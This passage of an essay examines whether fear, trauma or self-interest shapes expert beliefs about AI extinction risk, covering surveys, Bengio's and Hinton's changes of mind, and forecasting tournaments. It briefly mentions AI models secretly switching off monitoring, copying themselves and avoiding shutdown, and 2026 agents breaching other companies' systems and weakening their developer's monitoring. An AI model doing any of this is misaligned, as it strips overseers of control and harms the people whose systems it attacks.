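Another dispute was whether people have to deal with their fear before they can do anything useful. One reader replied that almost all the important work in history was probably done by people who were still sorting out their emotions. Valentine answered that he didn't expect people to heal every trauma first, only to resolve this one or at least learn to notice when it was influencing them. Someone else suggested having a frightened group and a calm group work on the same research problem. That experiment would be a good way to settle this dispute, but it wouldn't show whether AI is dangerous.

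Valentine's warning sign has a similar limit. A commenter imagined being locked in a room without water, behind a door with a five-digit combination lock. Trying every combination, at one a second, would take almost 28 hours. Nothing depends on the next few minutes, but the prisoner is in real danger and had better start. Another commenter rightly replied that a pounding heart wouldn't help anyone turn the dials. If a patient's pulse races at a diagnosis of cancer, that doesn't help treat the tumour, but it isn't a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

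### Why would trauma affect only this subject?

One critic of the 2025 post thought it implausible that childhood trauma had distorted so many accomplished researchers' judgment about AI but not about subjects where results can be checked. Valentine could reply that a bias might survive only where nothing corrects it. Colleagues can find the gaps in a gloomy mathematician's proof, but nobody can yet show that a p(doom) estimate is mistaken.

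The theory has more trouble explaining people outside LessWrong. The 1,321 AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey question about extinction or a similar disaster gave a median probability of 5%, and the mood on one forum can't account for that. Some of the worried researchers surely had painful childhoods, but so did some who answered 0%, so trauma could explain the difference only if it were more common among the worried. Valentine had no data on this. A questionnaire about early trauma wouldn't help much, because people don't remember infancy, but researchers who have followed the same people since birth could ask them about AI.

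Other hidden motives are also easy to think of. One reader suggested that believing the world is doomed gives people an excuse not to wash the dishes. If we can attribute the belief to distress when people are upset and to convenience when they aren't, we can explain it in anyone.

Valentine's best argument was that we can't tell from the case for doom how much fear has distorted it. He asked readers to compare a world that is heading for disaster with one in which terrified people only imagine that it is. People in both worlds would produce compelling arguments for doom, so collecting more of them wouldn't show which world we live in. A commenter objected that terror and disaster can occur together, and Valentine himself had mentioned a person having a panic attack inside a burning building. If we learned that the people making an argument were terrified, we should trust their judgment less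 and be less certain about AI, but their fear wouldn't show that AI is safe.

### Waiting for 2028

Valentine proposed checking his theory in 2028. He wrote in mid-2025 that if the situation then feels "basically like it does today", people who focus on doom should pause and seriously reconsider. He expected them to say instead that powerful AI was taking slightly longer than they had thought but was still imminent. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, had recently published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Valentine wanted a test on record before anyone knew how that forecast would turn out.

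A commenter replied that the date made no sense for most of the people it was meant for. Most people he knew who expected very powerful AI fairly soon thought it would come between 2032 and 2037. He wrote that "most people do not expect anything particularly terrible to have happened by 2028".

Reaching 2028 without anything terrible happening would be only weak evidence against the worriers. Suppose the chance of something terrible before then is 10% if they are right and zero if Valentine is right. Someone who began by giving each side a 50% chance of being right should afterwards give the worriers about 47%, which is hardly a reason to change one's life.

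Another commenter pointed out that slow progress would be evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, not how dangerous it will be. The obvious way to test the danger is to build superintelligence and see what happens, which the commenter compared to pulling a trigger to see whether the gun is loaded.

The date was more useful to people frightened by *AI 2027*, who would have good reason to think again if 2028 looked just like 2025. The scenario had its own animated website and a YouTube video, so members of the public were more likely to have heard of 2027 than of 2035.

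That now seems unlikely. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less, so it had to build longer ones as the models improved (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

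METR also found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, had calculated the same yearly rate and predicted that it would fall in 2026 or 2027, but it hadn't fallen by November. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress also sped up on several other measures after companies released models in 2024 that were trained to reason at length. But these measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and progress on other work may not have accelerated as much.

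A listener who suspects a Shepard tone can check the pitch with a frequency meter. METR's tests provide a similar check for AI, because the models' scores don't depend on how anybody feels about them. AI has become much more capable since Valentine wrote his post, so growing alarm since 2025 isn't just a response to an illusory rise. But the tests don't measure how likely AI is to kill anyone, and some of the alarm could still have other causes.

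Forecasts are more susceptible to mood. In the discussion of the 2025 post, Valentine said that if distress was driving them, powerful AI should keep arriving later than people predicted, though he thought this would be a slow and noisy way to detect it. The first reply seemed to fit his guess. One of the people who wrote *AI 2027* said they had honestly believed in such an early date but now gave even odds by the end of 2028, about a year later than their earlier forecast. But they also said they had found the change "really nice, psychologically", which may count against his explanation, since someone who needed doom to be close might not have welcomed a delay.

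Then the dates moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 reported that all its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

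These forecasts make 2028 a more informative date than when Valentine chose it. If AI still can't replace the best human researchers in January 2028, the AI Futures Project will again have predicted progress too early, unless companies slow down on purpose. Valentine foresaw that a frightening forecast might lead people to prevent what it predicts. But the group could be wrong about the speed of AI progress and right about the danger, or the other way round.

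Valentine also described the condition in two ways, and both have problems. In the first, people should reconsider if 2028 feels like mid-2025, but AI has already changed too much for that, so nobody will have to. Elsewhere in the post, he wrote that people should look inward if by 2028 they see more evidence of "increasing direness than of actual manifest doom". That will be true in almost any world where humanity is still alive and AI is still improving, including one where disaster comes in 2032.

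### Are anxious people more afraid of AI?

Researchers can more easily test whether anxious people in general think worse of AI. For *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 402 US residents online in June 2023. As Hedrih explains in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned some participants to chat with ChatGPT or one of two companion chatbots for at least ten minutes. Everyone then rated statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world" and answered questionnaires about personality, self-esteem, social skills and loneliness.

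Most participants disagreed with the statements about doom. People who scored lower on neuroticism, the tendency to become anxious or upset easily, generally viewed AI's large-scale effects more favourably. So did people who were less lonely, more agreeable, more socially confident or more at ease with technology.

Such a pattern can be statistically significant and still very weak. In a sample of 402, a correlation of only about 0.1 would pass the usual significance test, yet it would account for just 1% of the variation in people's attitudes. Krägeloh, Melekhov and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)*, surveyed 604 Americans and found that attitudes to AI were only weakly related to psychological distress. Other studies offer some support for the link. *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence* reports that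 Saudi nursing students who scored high on neuroticism had more negative views of AI. *Attitudes towards AI* describes an earlier study in which neurotic people found a humanlike robot eerier than others did. But finding a robot eerie or fearing for a nursing job is different from expecting AI to cause human extinction.

The wording of the American survey may also have created part of the link, because people who worry a lot are more likely to agree with any sentence that begins "I worry that". Someone could think an AI takeover quite likely and feel calm, or give it a chance of one in a thousand and still worry. Researchers would have to ask for a probability as well to separate the feeling from the estimate. We also can't learn much about LessWrong from these results, since Valentine's theory is about a small group of people who have spent years thinking about AI, and most of these participants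 weren't worried.

Suppose, though, that a better survey found that anxious people put p(doom) at 12% on average and calm people at 4%. Anxiety might be making the first group exaggerate the danger, but calm might equally be making the second group overlook it. The correlation can't show which group is wrong, because it would be the same whether the evidence supported an estimate of 4% or 12%.

The belief may also cause the anxiety. One member of the LessWrong community talked with a few hundred people as they came to take the possibility of superintelligence seriously, and thought the process was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. Some could no longer relax with friends or at the beach. Others agonized over buying a hot cocoa, because the money might help humanity survive. A survey taken at that point would find them anxious and afraid of AI, even if they had been calm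 before they heard the arguments.

A third factor might cause both anxiety and dislike of AI. For example, someone with an insecure job may be anxious because of the job and dislike AI because it could take the job away. Researchers can adjust for such factors, as Billet and colleagues did for neuroticism in their study of end-of-the-world beliefs, but only if they have measured them.

To learn whether anxiety causes belief in AI risk, researchers would have to change people's anxiety and see whether their beliefs changed too. A commenter on Valentine's 2025 post suggested measuring the mood of people who fear AI before and after they take up exercise, meditation or another healthy practice, and checking whether those who feel better are also more likely to stop believing in the danger. It would be better to assign the treatment at random, since people who choose to meditate may differ in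 other ways. If the treatment lowered p(doom), we would know that anxiety had been raising it, but not whether the new estimate was more accurate.

To test whether anxiety distorts beliefs about AI risk, people would have to make predictions that can be checked soon. Anxious and calm volunteers could forecast METR's next time horizon, or the number of serious incidents with AI agents in the coming year. If the anxious volunteers kept predicting faster progress and more trouble than occurred, it would be fair to suspect that their p(doom) was too high as well. It would be equally fair to suspect that the calm volunteers' p(doom) was too low if they kept predicting too little of both.

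## Self-interest as an explanation of both denial and alarm

Each side of the debate about AI risk accuses the other of acting out of self-interest. People who fear AI say that researchers deny the danger because their work, income and self-respect depend on doing so. Sceptics answer that people who raise the alarm gain money and reputation from it.

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99.9%, argued that many AI researchers and executives have an obvious conflict of interest, because taking the danger seriously threatens their freedom to develop AI without regulation. He compared their denial to that of oil companies, which rejected public concern about climate change "despite knowing better". This comparison implies that they are lying, but researchers whose reasoning is motivated believe their own conclusions.

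### Bengio looks back

*Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, from August 2023, gives Yoshua Bengio's account of why he hadn't worried sooner. He had worked on AI since 1986, and for most of that time it was so far below human ability that he didn't think about its misuse. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood the argument that a superhuman AI might not do what people intend. But he hadn't taken in what this meant for his own career, and he went on feeling good about his work while "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe.

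Bengio thinks it is human nature to push away the thought that your work could be hugely destructive, or to find a reassuring argument, because the thought hurts and most people want to believe they are doing something good. He told TIME that facing it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb.

He also had ordinary reasons for not worrying. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and that it would probably work so differently from existing systems that nobody could design safety measures for it yet. Someone with no career at stake could easily have agreed, given what AI could do in 2019.

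ChatGPT changed his mind. He first looked for its failures and found some. This might have been motivated reasoning, but careful scientists also test surprising claims this way. Within a month or two he was impressed, and after GPT-4 came out he estimated with 90% confidence that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. He still had the same career and self-image to protect, but that wasn't enough to preserve his old belief. This fits Kunda's view that people can believe what they like only while they can find reasons for it.

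Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind at about the same time. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. According to Bengio's summary of a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge that May, Hinton argued that a machine that learned by the same principles as a human brain would soon overtake it. Computers calculate exactly, and copies of a model can share what they have learned far faster than people can by talking, which conveys about 39 bits per second.

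Hinton changed his mind about AI risk while he was still at Google, then left to speak freely. If his job had been blinding him to the risk, we would expect him to have changed his mind after leaving. This order suggests that the job had limited what he felt able to say more than what he believed.

Both men were looking back after changing sides, when earlier calm can easily look like avoidance. Bengio's account also shows that someone can want to believe something and still not believe it. He writes in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he would really like to be convinced that we need not worry. When he wrote about his change of mind, he had a 20-month-old grandchild, and some days he wished he could just brush the thoughts away.

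### Ng's list of incentives

*The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter Andrew Ng wrote in The Batch for Halloween 2024, is the best-known version of the accusation that people benefit from raising alarm about AI. Ng is a computer scientist who teaches AI online and invests in AI companies. He wanted to explain why some people who know a lot about AI warn of human extinction, which he considers closer to science fiction than science.

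His first explanation is competition. Companies that train large models have urged governments to heavily regulate their competitors, including those that release open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some entrepreneurs have also used the supposed danger to interest investors, since a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. Frightening people is also an easy way to get attention.

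People can also benefit from fear of AI by offering protection. A company can promise that its AI will be safe, unlike its competitors', and a legislator can promise to protect voters when other legislators won't. Others could build a business on helping companies comply with new rules. Ng points to what he considers a conflict of interest of this kind involving a prominent backer of SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic AI risks that Governor Newsom vetoed.

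Ng then describes how someone might become an alarmist without planning to. He has seen people make mild statements about the dangers of AI, receive attention or praise, and grow more extreme over time. They feel they must stay consistent with their earlier statements, a tendency called commitment and consistency bias, and could end up believing everything they say.

This bias toward consistency can work against alarm too. Bengio and Hinton had publicly championed their field for decades, so consistency should have kept them optimistic. LeCun has dismissed the danger for years and may feel just as committed. Sam Altman wasn't consistent. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023 he was saying he didn't think we would all go extinct.

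Ng writes that a particular person's motives are hard to guess, so when he argues about a policy he usually sticks to what it would do, such as whether it would stifle open source. He finds that understanding people's motives helps him empathize with them and predict what they will do, but he thinks arguments about substance should count most. He also discloses his own loyalties to open source and the AI community.

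This is good advice, but Ng assumes in the letter, without arguing for it, that the extinction scenarios are wrong, and then asks why people believe in them. A reader who thinks the scenarios are plausible can answer more simply that some experts looked at the evidence and became worried.

### A sales pitch that the sellers believe

When Hubinger gave his estimate in September 2026, Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people widely saw his post as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing.

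Several critics that autumn took a position between these two. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, says in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the risk can be real and the warning can still help sell AI, "intentional or not". He jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely answer some work emails. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) similarly reads the warnings as insiders' claims that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment.

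The science writer Philip Ball believes that Hubinger and Coxon meant what they said. But Ball (2026) adds, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, that alarm might become a kind of salesmanship. In Prospect in October, Ball proposed a motive closer to vanity than greed. He thinks Silicon Valley has promoted a myth of super-smart men whose inventions the rest of us can't understand, and now seems to believe it. On this account, their high opinion of their own intelligence leads them to think AI is so dangerous.

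The introduction to Ball's Prospect essay calls extinction by AI a story imposed by the AI industry. But Ball himself mentions earlier warnings by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling AI.

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz is more suspicious of executives. *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (Véliz, 2026) advises people to ask who benefits if they believe a prediction, and whether the person making it has money or fame at stake. She thinks most predictions contain hidden orders. A technology executive might scare people into giving him more power by promising to control the terrifying thing he is creating. But when The Irish Times asked her why people disagree about the risk, she said there were many reasons, including historical perspective and appetite for risk. She said that for some people the warnings might be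 partly a marketing strategy.

Véliz's questions apply equally to reassuring predictions. A company that makes AI chips benefits if people believe that AI is safe.

Once critics accept that a warning is sincere, its usefulness as marketing doesn't explain why anyone believes it. An umbrella seller profits from a forecast of rain, but may believe it because of the same weather report everyone else saw. To explain the belief by self-interest, critics would have to show that the profit influenced it.

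### Does it pay to frighten people?

If alarm is good for business, we would expect companies to use it in their advertising. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Some of the commercials suggest using AI to organize a book club or write a child's fan letter. These themes and uses have nothing to do with extinction. But companies may think that fear impresses investors and puts off consumers.

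Companies in other dangerous industries have usually played the danger down. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) describes a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, where cigarette executives decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril writes that even the nuclear industry always minimized the risk of a catastrophe. He thinks AI executives have found a new method, which is to talk about future threats so that politicians worry less about present ones and trust the companies to manage their own inventions.

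His main example is from September 2023, when the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning in a speech and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. He says she later pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act. He doubts that executives planned this at a secret meeting, and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it.

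If it were profitable to say that a product might kill everyone, we might expect the nuclear industry in Kayser-Bril's history to have tried it, since a reactor also seems more powerful if it can destroy a city. Perhaps AI executives behave differently because some of them feared AI before they had any to sell. Altman wrote his warning before OpenAI existed, and The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* reports that OpenAI's backers founded it partly because they feared what Google would do with the technology.

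Most leaders of the largest technology companies haven't tried to sell AI by stressing its danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have all played down the danger, although their companies gain as much from excitement about AI as any others.

Critics also disagree about what the companies want from governments. Ng thinks alarm brings regulation that hurts competitors, while Kayser-Bril thinks it keeps regulation away. A company could want both, for example strict licences for powerful new models and no liability for deepfakes. But if critics can choose between these theories after seeing what governments do, they can explain a new law and the absence of one equally well.

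SB 1047 showed how AI companies would respond to a real bill. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most of the burden would have fallen on large developers. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, although OpenAI's Sam Altman had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction the year before. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

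OpenAI's opposition doesn't fit the idea that it raised the alarm to get regulation. Ng could reply that a company may warn in general terms to look responsible, yet fight any law specific enough to cost it money. Anthropic may have been shaping the law to suit itself, which economists call regulatory capture, or it may have wanted a law but disliked parts of the draft.

The Standard reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and others who want faster progress accuse worriers of being a front for companies that want to crush their rivals. The accusers have money at stake too. Andreessen and his allies spend heavily on politicians who promote the growth of AI, and Anthropic is leading an effort to match them. A company would lobby like this whether it wanted to prevent a disaster or to hurt its competitors, so the spending doesn't reveal its motive.

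### People with nothing to sell

Some people who don't profit from alarm about AI are alarmed too, which would be surprising if alarm came mainly from self-interest. The three Chalmers mathematicians who put the risk at 60 to 80% had no AI company to promote, and worry is common among researchers outside the leading companies. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a survey of 1,580 researchers from December 2024. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. According to the survey report, staff of the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the places where the survey found its participants. Only about a tenth of the people invited replied, though, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer.

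Some people who have little to lose by worrying about AI are also calm about it. The Irish Times describes a study involving 89 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, and other experts. The study put the chance of extinction from AI by the end of the century at 0.38%. Superforecasters' reputations depend on the accuracy of their predictions rather than on AI being safe. Véliz thinks they are probably closer to the truth.

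A more direct test would compare researchers in industry with those at universities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gives separate figures for each group. The table shows their average agreement with four statements, from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). "Advanced AI" here means AI that does science better than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Industry | Academics | Safety researchers |
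|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| Advanced AI is too far away to worry about | 2.93 | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.14 |

People in industry were a little more likely than academics to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, as we would expect if self-interest led to denial. But they were slightly less dismissive on the other three statements. They disagreed most strongly that safety work wastes time, even though that work takes up their employers' time. Fewer than 20 of the 111 respondents worked in industry, so all these differences could easily be due to chance.

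Safety researchers were far more worried than everyone else. A sceptic could say they worry because their jobs depend on the danger being real. But the worry may have led them to the job. Most of them came from a single fellowship in AI safety, and people who think AI is harmless have little reason to apply for one. Similarly, people who already think AI is safe may be more willing to build it.

### Giving up money, and staying

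It is easier to believe that someone is not warning for profit if the warning costs them money. Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic by leaving when he did. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, risking shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

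Such sacrifices are evidence against greed as a motive, but not against a wish for attention, which Ng also lists. Coxon became famous within days, and Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts are widely read. But neither could have been sure that anyone would listen.

Many worried employees stay at AI companies. The nonprofit Palisade Research filmed interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and published twelve of them after Coxon resigned. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss.

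We can't tell from these interviews how common such views are. Palisade approached people through its own contacts and says that those who agreed to be interviewed mostly had something to say, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. When marketing came up, Mary Phuong of DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious, because an AI company pays her.

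Nanda says he would leave DeepMind if he didn't believe that his work directly reduces the risk. Staying for that reason is consistent with sincerely putting the risk at 10%, though critics might think that anyone who did so would resign. Lowering the chance of extinction by only one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, out of eight billion. But if he also helped DeepMind to build more powerful AI, and that raised the chance by two in a million, he would be doing more harm than good.

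Self-interest seems more likely to influence this judgment than the 10% estimate. Nobody can measure whether one researcher's work has raised or lowered the risk by a millionth, and one answer lets him keep a comfortable, well-paid job. He could therefore be honest about the danger and still fool himself about his own part in it. Hinton told the New York Times that he consoled himself with the "normal excuse" that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't. Irving is less willing to accept a similar excuse from companies. He thinks they exaggerate how much they need to coordinate with one another and could stop on their own.

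Comparing what people say in public and in private would help identify deliberate marketing. If executives were using fear to sell AI, they should sound more alarmed in the press than among friends. But according to Axios, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but express fear privately. That is one man's account of other people's conversations, and anonymous surveys of executives would be better evidence.

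### Why a motive is hard to prove

The psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020, about research on politics, that people can interpret evidence in a way that suits them without having a motive to do so. In a typical experiment, people read evidence that favours one political party, and that party's supporters rate the evidence as stronger than its opponents do. Psychologists often take this as proof of motivated reasoning, but the two groups also already had different beliefs, and it is sensible to be more suspicious of a study that contradicts what you have good reason to believe.

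Suppose Anna and Ben read a study reporting that an AI model secretly switches off its monitoring. Before reading it, both thought there was a 70% chance that the study would be sound. Anna thought it 60% likely that the model secretly switches off its monitoring, and Ben thought it 5% likely. Assume that a sound study always gets the right answer and that a faulty one reports the behaviour half the time, whether or not the model does it.

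For Ben, the chance that the study is sound and finds the behaviour is 0.70 × 0.05, or 3.5%. The chance that it is faulty and reports the behaviour anyway is 0.30 × 0.50, or 15%. After seeing the result, he should think the study is only 19% likely to be sound (3.5 ÷ 18.5). The same calculation gives 74% for Anna.

Ben will probably call it a bad study and Anna a good one. Both have reasoned correctly from their prior beliefs, but if Ben works for an AI company and Anna for a safety nonprofit, an observer might conclude that each is defending an employer. Ben should still become more worried, since by his own figures the chance that the model switches off its monitoring has risen from 5% to 23%. If he didn't become more worried at all, we would have more reason to suspect a motive, although he might just think that faulty studies are more common than this example assumes.

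In the debate about AI, beliefs and interests are especially hard to separate because people choose jobs that fit what they already think. Asking people about their motives doesn't help much, because a self-serving bias has the most effect when the person hasn't noticed it. Bengio warns that people on both sides, himself included, may have such biases.

### Giving people a motive at random

Researchers can get round this problem by assigning the motive at random. The economist Linda Babcock and her colleagues did something like this in a 1995 experiment based on a lawsuit over a road accident. Participants played either the injured person or the defendant and guessed how much a judge would award, with a small reward for an accurate guess. The two sides' guesses were much further apart when people learned their role before reading the evidence than when they learned it afterwards. Those who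 knew their role first seem to have interpreted the evidence in their own favour.

A similar experiment could test both explanations of beliefs about AI. Researchers would recruit people with technical knowledge but no settled view and give them a long file of test results on an AI system. They would randomly assign participants to earn a bonus if a review board approved the system for release, a bonus if the board rejected it, or a flat fee. Half of each group would learn their payment terms before reading the file, and half after. Everyone would then privately predict the results of further tests that the researchers had already run on the system, with extra pay for accuracy.

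Because of the lottery, the groups would start with similar beliefs, so prior beliefs could not explain a large gap between their predictions. It would support the explanation of denial if people who profited from release expected too little trouble, and Ng's claim if people who profited from rejection expected too much. Both could happen, and the experiment would show which effect was larger. If the gap appeared only among people who knew about their bonus before reading the file, the bonus would have affected how they read it, not just what they said.

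Bengio, though, was describing a threat to his self-respect, not to a bonus. Yampolskiy quotes the researcher Seth Baum as saying that people become more receptive to information that threatens their sense of self-worth when that sense is firmer. This suggests a test. Researchers could ask a random half of a group of AI engineers to write about something else they are proud of, such as raising their children, before the whole group reads an argument that AI could cause extinction. If the engineers had been avoiding worry to protect their self-respect, those who did the writing should become more worried than the others. If they were calm because of what they already knew about AI, the writing should make little difference.

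An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't closely reproduce a career that began in 1986. Researchers could get closer if an AI company with too many good applicants chose among them by lottery, and both the winners and the losers were surveyed for several years. But the winners would also work with new models weeks before the public sees them, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out, so they might change their minds because of the models rather than the salary. A better study would compare new employees paid partly in shares with others paid the same amount entirely in cash, if any company would agree to assign the form of pay at random.

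## What happens when people who disagree about AI risk exchange arguments

Two people with opposite views of AI risk can compare their reasons, whatever first led them to those views. Sharing evidence should narrow their disagreement if beliefs about AI rested on reasons alone, but should have no effect if those beliefs rested on temperament alone.

However, even perfect reasoners don't always end up agreeing. The mathematician Robert Aumann showed that two of them must reach the same estimate if they start with the same prior beliefs and each knows what the other now thinks. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the doubtful assumption is that their priors are identical. Anna and Ben, who read the same study of an AI model and drew different conclusions, had different priors. So if two people still disagree after a long discussion, that doesn't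 prove that either is being irrational. It is better evidence of irrationality if someone's estimate doesn't change at all, or if they can't say what would change it.

### Eight weeks of argument

In the summer of 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters joined a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They could earn rewards for persuasive arguments as well as for accurate forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The superforecasters gave the 0.38% estimate of the chance of extinction from AI that The Irish Times reported. Kauk notes that the experts' estimates differed from theirs by roughly a factor of ten, so the two groups still disagreed widely after months of trying to persuade each other.

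The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller, more intensive version, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts, recommended by effective altruists and by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

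At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Many participants said their views had changed for reasons other than the arguments they had heard.

The two groups moved towards each other by similar proportions, with the worried group's odds falling by a quarter and the sceptics' rising by a fifth. Nearly all the movement in percentage points came from the worried side, but a sceptic who starts at 0.10% can't fall by five points. The groups had started very far apart, and the worried group's odds went from about 330 times the sceptics' before the project to about 210 times afterwards.

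These participants may not have been unusually stubborn. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their academic opponents whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result either, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well. But a commenter on its post noticed that the worried group began its summary of its own position by saying that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely, while the sceptics' summary of that position left this out. The omission matters because someone who thinks doom requires a series of steps will reach a much lower estimate of the risk than someone who thinks survival does.

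### What kept the two groups apart

The groups agreed about more than their estimates suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that within the next thousand years AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%.

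The two groups disagreed much more about timing. The median forecast for when AI will replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. They also disagreed about how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

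"Denial" describes these sceptics poorly. They spent 80 hours on the subject and gave a 30% chance of a terrible outcome in the long run, and many called their own low estimates worryingly high.

The institute traced part of the disagreement to broader views of the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

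This difference could be one of temperament, but a commenter suggested a simpler cause. Explaining why the future will break with the past takes more steps than pointing to the record to argue that it won't. This fits what Koçak and colleagues found among podcast guests, whose pessimistic conclusions about AI rested on an average of 5.85 premises and whose optimistic ones rested on 5.47. Another commenter replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for their length. Researchers would have to test the same people on another subject to learn whether the worried group trusts such arguments in general or only this one.

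The institute also noticed that the sceptics met more deadlines and answered more emails than the worried experts, so the sceptics may have been more conscientious. But nobody gave the participants a personality test, and the worried experts may have missed deadlines because they had demanding jobs.

### Questions that could change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best that will be answered by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group will find that AI has dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said such a demonstration would affect them more than any theory, and the worried group said that years of progress without one would reassure them. But the institute expected one of its top cruxes to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

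The gap is hard to close partly because, under the rule Carlsmith described, a person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later. Suppose a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% says that a certain finding would raise it to 10%. To be consistent, she can give that finding at most a 1% chance, because 1% of 10% is already 0.1%. She must therefore think it very unlikely that she will see any evidence strong enough to bring her close to the worried group.

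She may still see it. In 2026 AI agents broke into other companies' systems and weakened the monitoring of their own developer, which is at least close to what the sceptics had asked for. Asking the same 11 people for new estimates would be a good test of whether they meant what they said in 2023.

Another highly informative crux for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. This could reflect conformity, or the sensible inference that a colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something.

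Koçak and colleagues reached a similar picture of the disagreement without bringing anyone together. They used language models to compare 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, and in 82% of the pairs the two conclusions were incompatible. They then used the models to look for the premises that the two speakers would have to settle first. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, disagree about whether good AI systems could undo the damage done by bad ones. Marc Andreessen and Yudkowsky have a more basic disagreement about whether arguments that AI could cause human extinction make testable claims.

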